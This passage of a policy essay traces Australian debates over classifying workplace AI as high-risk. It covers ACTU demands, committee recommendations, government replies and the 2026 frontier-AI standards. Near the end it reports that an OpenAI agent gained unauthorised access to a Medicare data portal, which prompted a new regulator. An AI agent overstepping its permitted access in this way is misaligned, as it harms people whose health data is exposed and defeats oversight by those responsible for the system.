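One of the two demands it does cite, the right to challenge, lets a worker ask someone else to review a decision. The reviewer decides, so the worker has no veto. The other, the right to reject AI, would be a veto in the fields where it applied, and the ACTU Congress worded it loosely enough to give the Minerals Council some grounds for concern.

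The Minerals Council also described how a veto could arise in practice. A union that thought consultation was inadequate could go to the Fair Work Commission, which might have the power to decide whether the plan went ahead. The Commission would make the decision, not the union, but a long enough delay can end a project. This is a reasonable worry about compulsory consultation before decisions, but it would apply equally if the law classified no AI as high-risk.

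A later ACTU proposal comes closer to a veto than anything in the guardrails. In July 2025 the ACTU called for enforceable agreements that would compel employers to consult staff before introducing AI (Pollock, 2025, *Unions want AI rules tightened*). The ACTU's assistant secretary argued that organisations without such an agreement should lose government contracts and funding such as research and development incentives (iTnews, *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*). If an agreement needed the consent of the workforce or its union, withholding consent could be very expensive for some employers.

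### Narrower ways to classify AI at work

The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted to keep the principles and add a list of high-risk uses, such as AI for hiring, promotion and dismissal. The list would not be exhaustive, so a harmful rostering system that wasn't on it could still count as high-risk under the principles. This addresses much of the Productivity Commission's objection to lists, though the Productivity Commission wanted examples only as guidance. Per Capita's *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) also asked for a list of specific activities. The Parliament of Australia's committee report *The Future of Work* (2025) later recommended classifying employment uses as high-risk.

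The Human Technology Institute preferred to treat AI's use in employment as evidence of high risk that other facts could outweigh. It redrafted the principles to add the setting in which an organisation uses AI, the public benefits, and the relative likelihood of good and bad effects, and proposed weighing all the factors in a matrix. It also wanted to replace the department's phrase about defamation with "legal or similarly significant effect", and gave employment opportunities as an example of something that AI could significantly affect.

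Its example of the problem with lists was a tool that manages stationery for hospital staff, which would be high-risk if everything in healthcare were. A list could also miss a supermarket that matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles, because the setting sounds harmless. The stationery example is a good argument against the ACTU's rule but a weaker one against the European employment entry, which covers particular uses rather than everything that happens in a workplace.

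The institute also proposed that an independent authority should review organisations' assessments of their own systems. This addresses the problem of self-assessment, but the developer or deployer would be the one to ask for the review, and an employer that found its own assessment convenient would have no reason to ask. The proposal would help workers more if they or their unions could start a review, or if review were compulsory for employment systems. The institute did allow for compulsory review in some settings, and gave weapons as the example.

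The Victorian Trades Hall Council (VTHC) asked for risk assessments of workplace AI and a public register of high-risk systems. These proposals suggest that some uses would get closer attention than others, since assessments would have little purpose if every use were rated high-risk. VTHC was tougher in also wanting union oversight of workplace AI, penalties for employers that misuse it, and a ban on AI in industrial relations, none of which would follow from the ACTU's classification.

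The arguments for the ACTU's claim best support treating AI used to hire, pay, roster, monitor, promote, discipline or dismiss people as high-risk by default, unless it meets a narrow exemption that workers can have reviewed. This default would cover the retailer's CV scanner and both versions of its roster, but not its transcription tool. It would also need to list systems that set the pace of work without assessing anyone, which neither the European list nor the Human Rights Commission's examples clearly include.

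## What did parliament and the government do about it?

By the end of 2024 the ACTU was asking for a binding law on AI and for AI that affects work to count as high-risk. Two parliamentary committees soon recommended both. The government decided in 2025 to rely on existing laws instead. In 2026 it promised binding AI rules aimed at the companies that build the most advanced models. Employers that use AI on their staff gained no new duties.

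### What the two committees recommended

Australian governments don't have to follow a parliamentary committee's recommendations, though they normally reply to them. The Senate committee that had listed the ACTU as a witness in May 2024 was the first to report. Labor, the governing party, held two of the committee's six seats, so it needed other members' votes to pass recommendations.

In November 2024, the Australian Senate's report *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) called for "dedicated legislation to regulate high-risk uses of AI" across the whole economy. This was the third of the department's legal routes, a new AI Act. The committee wanted the Act to define high-risk uses through principles and a non-exhaustive list of specific uses, including general-purpose models such as large language models. Although a model isn't a use, listing these models would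 have applied the guardrails to the ones behind most office assistants, whatever staff did with them.

The committee recommended that the final definition clearly include "the use of AI that impacts on the rights of people at work", whether the government settled on principles or a list. It wanted the government to extend work health and safety law to the workplace risks of AI. It also wanted the government to consult workers, employers and their organisations thoroughly on the need for further regulation. This last recommendation applied only to government rule-making and wouldn't have required employers to consult their staff.

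The committee's members did not all agree. Senators from the Coalition, then the main opposition, commented on all 13 recommendations but proposed no alternatives, as the Australian Government (2026) noted in its reply. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock added their own recommendations.

A House of Representatives committee released its report on the digital transformation of workplaces in February 2025. Its first recommendation, in the list that the Parliament of Australia published, has three parts:

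- give high-risk status to AI with "employment related purposes", such as "recruitment, referral, hiring, remuneration, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer or termination"
- bring in the department's proposed mandatory guardrails
- give industry more seats on the department's AI expert group

The committee did not choose a legal route for the guardrails. Neither its list nor the government's reply includes any minority recommendations.

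The ACTU and the two committees differed on which AI to cover. The ACTU's October sentence covers AI that affects work "in any manner". The Senate committee also went by effects, but only effects on rights, while the House committee went by what an employer uses the system for.

The hypothetical retailer's meeting transcription tool changes the minute-taker's job, which is enough for the ACTU to consider it high-risk. Neither committee's wording on work would cover the tool, because it probably doesn't affect her rights and taking minutes isn't an employment purpose. If a manager began searching the transcripts to decide whom to promote, the House wording would then apply. The CV scanner is plainly high-risk under the House wording. The Senate wording is less clear, because a rejected applicant isn't a person "at work", though the committee's general principles would presumably protect her.

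Rostering probably counts as an employment purpose too, but the House committee's examples do not mention it or the monitoring of workers. This is almost certainly because the committee took its wording from the department, whose table of overseas laws gives the same nine examples in the same order. The ACTU had asked for the conclusion the committee reached, and the Australian Human Rights Commission had wanted something similar.

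On employment law, the House committee went well beyond the Senate committee. It recommended a review of the Fair Work Act to ensure that it covers decisions made with AI and that employers remain liable for them. It wanted workers to have a legal right to an explanation, modelled on European law, and a ban on AI making final decisions without human oversight. It also wanted to prohibit the sale of workers' data and let the Fair Work Commission handle workers' privacy disputes. Much of this resembles the ACTU Congress policy of June 2024.

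The House committee also recommended stronger duties to consult workers "before, during, and after the introduction of new technology". The ACTU wanted consultation earlier, before the employer made its final decision. Under the committee's wording, an employer that signed a contract in March and installed the software in June could comply by first consulting workers in May.

### From a high-risk label to enforceable agreements

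The government had not replied to either committee when the ACTU put forward a new proposal in July 2025. The ACTU still wanted an AI Act, but also AI Implementation Agreements. These would be enforceable agreements on consultation, which its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, hoped to tie to government contracts and funding.

These agreements would apply whether or not a system was high-risk. They might provide retraining or another job for a payroll clerk replaced by accurate software, whom the guardrails would barely help. The proposal also let the government act without first defining high-risk AI, by putting conditions on its own spending.

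The National AI Plan, which the government released on 2 December 2025, took neither course. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the mandatory guardrails. The government wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and that existing regulators would be responsible for their own fields. It offered businesses voluntary guidance and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

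The chapter contains no formal rejection of the guardrails, but the government had designed a policy that didn't need them. This also made the argument over definitions largely irrelevant, because the label "high-risk" would trigger no obligations without the ten duties.

The government set up an AI Safety Institute to support the existing regulators, with A$29.8 million in funding over four years. The institute tests advanced models and advises on gaps in the law, but it isn't a regulator itself. Trade unions and Microsoft both welcomed it, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

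The plan promised workers training, consultation and continued "tripartite" talks between government, employers and unions. The Australian Government later described the aim as giving workers "a meaningful say" and a share of the benefits. This part of the plan resembles the policy of the ACTU Congress, which had asked for tripartite rule-making in June 2024. But unions and employers already sat together on Safe Work Australia, the national health and safety body, and on a national council for workplace relations, so the government could have chosen tripartite talks out of habit. Such talks also don't give workers any rights they can enforce against their employers.

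### How the government answered the committees

The government replied to the House committee in March 2026 and tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April, more than a year after each report. In both replies it grouped the committee's recommendations by theme and described its current work, but did not say whether it accepted, noted or declined any particular one. It was clearer about two recommendations from the royal commission into Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients, stating in the Senate reply that it had accepted them.

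The right-hand column of this table is therefore an interpretation.

| Recommendation | What the government offered | Outcome in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated AI law (Senate) | Existing laws, with advice from the AI Safety Institute | Not adopted |
| High-risk status for AI at work (both) | Nothing on the definition | Not adopted |
| The ten mandatory guardrails (House) | Existing laws and voluntary guidance | Not adopted |
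| Health and safety law extended to AI (Senate) | Existing duties, and a review of the model laws | Under review |
| Consultation on further regulation (Senate) | Tripartite talks | Under way |
| A Fair Work Act review (House) | An analysis of workplace laws | Partly under way |
| Stronger duties to consult workers (House) | An account of existing duties | No new duty |
| A right to an explanation at work (House) | Existing duties on transparency and consultation | No new right |

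The Australian Government (2026) told the House committee that existing workplace laws covered the issues it had raised, because they apply whatever technology an employer uses. This is fair on some points. An employer can't escape liability by blaming software. If someone claims that an employer refused to hire her because of a protected attribute such as her sex, the employer has to prove that this wasn't the reason. ADM+S had suggested reversing the burden of proof, which the law already does for these claims. But the applicant still needs some ground for the allegation, and a rejection email from a CV scanner is unlikely to provide it.

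The government's answer on health and safety is less convincing. It said the duties of designers and suppliers covered software, but it also reported that Safe Work Australia was examining designers' duties to make sure they captured risks from software, including AI. This suggests that the existing duties may not clearly cover those risks. On surveillance, the government pointed out that the states and territories generally hold the power to regulate, so a worker's protection depends partly on where they work.

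Parts of the House reply read much like union policy. The government wrote that "workers' voices and union engagement must guide decisions on technology adoption", which is close to Mitchell's "no decision about us without us". But the employer obligations it listed were ones that already existed, such as consulting on roster changes, significant workplace changes and dismissals of 15 or more people. It added that unions could seek stronger duties through bargaining or the Fair Work Commission.

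The government was more willing to act as an employer and a customer. The public service commission was working with agencies and unions on guidance for consulting staff about AI. The government was also changing its standard contracts to keep suppliers accountable for their services when they used AI. The ACTU had wanted government purchasing power to support its Implementation Agreements. The contract terms used some of that power, but they concern what a supplier owes the government and don't require suppliers to reach any agreement with their own workers.

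One reason the government saw less urgency may be that it expected AI to change employment slowly. In the Senate reply, it cited an analysis by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, which put the most significant effects at least a decade away. The analysis assumed AI with the capabilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Much stronger models were in use by April 2026, so the analysis was a poor basis for deciding how long workplace law could wait.

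From 10 December 2026, a modest binding rule will require organisations covered by the Privacy Act to explain in their privacy policies what kinds of substantially automated decisions they make with personal information, where those decisions affect people's rights or interests. A job applicant could learn that a retailer screens CVs automatically, but not why it rejected hers. The ACTU Congress had wanted privacy protection extended to employee records. Until that happens, the rule will probably help applicants more than staff.

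### The AI standards of 2026

Three and a half months after the Senate reply, the government announced mandatory rules for AI after all. On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a set of legislated Australian Standards for AI. Albanese (2026) said in *AI in Australia's interests* that the standards would govern where companies build large data centres, how those centres use power and water, and how AI developers use the work of Australian artists and journalists. He also said it was "not our goal to try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk".

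In a media release named after the speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described the standards as a framework for "large data centres and AI training". Neither the speech nor the release included hiring, rostering or monitoring in the standards. Albanese mentioned work separately, saying the employment minister was discussing it with employers and unions.

Those discussions took place in a tripartite forum on AI and employment. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues listed workplace AI safety as one of the forum's five agreed priorities. Unions take part in the forum, so they can claim a direct role in this. But an agreed priority is much weaker than the AI Act that the Senate committee had recommended, and the ministers did not promise workplace legislation.

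The ACTU's demands had meanwhile moved closer to the government's agenda. In 2026 it argued that regulatory protections should be a precondition for training frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, in Australia. It had some leverage because the government wanted this investment, and the new Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had the task of helping to "unlock AI training in Australia". The condition would have much less effect on AI in workplaces, since a retailer in Sydney can buy rostering software developed in California.

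On 10 November 2026 Albanese widened the planned standards. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), all frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents

A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. Unlike a condition on local training, these rules would also apply to companies that train their models overseas.

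The planned law was not yet a bill before Parliament. In July Albanese was aiming to introduce it early in 2027, and Information Age still called the standards "forthcoming" on 11 November.

The announced duties overlap with parts of the 2024 guardrails, especially those on testing and security. They leave out the guardrails that would have helped workers most directly, which would have required employers to tell people about AI decisions and let them challenge the results. The retailer would have no new duty when it bought a CV scanner. Even if independent evaluators found the model behind the scanner secure, the scanner could still reject women more often than men. The eventual bill could be broader, but the November announcement did not include employment uses.

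In the ACTU's release *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, Mitchell nevertheless congratulated the Prime Minister on his "decisive action" and said that unions had campaigned for greater protections since 2024. In the same release, the ACTU complained that Qantas had announced 850 job cuts that day as it made more use of AI and outsourced work, after sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ and the software company Canva. None of the announced duties would have prevented those cuts. The ACTU added that workers needed rights against the harmful deployment of AI, which the new rules for developers would not give them.

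The regulator followed two years of union campaigning, but there is much better evidence that a data breach prompted it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government didn't learn of it until September. In *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, White described the new duties as the government's response to the breach. Albanese said it "can't be allowed to happen again". On the day he announced the regulator, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for AI companies that flagrantly break the rules.

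Albanese had promised legislated standards in July, two months before the government learned of the breach, so the breach cannot explain everything the government did. But those standards were mainly about data centres and copyright. The ACTU had been calling for an AI Act since at least November 2024, and in April 2026 the government was still defending its reliance on existing laws. The independent evaluations, incident reports and new regulator came only after the government learned of the breach.
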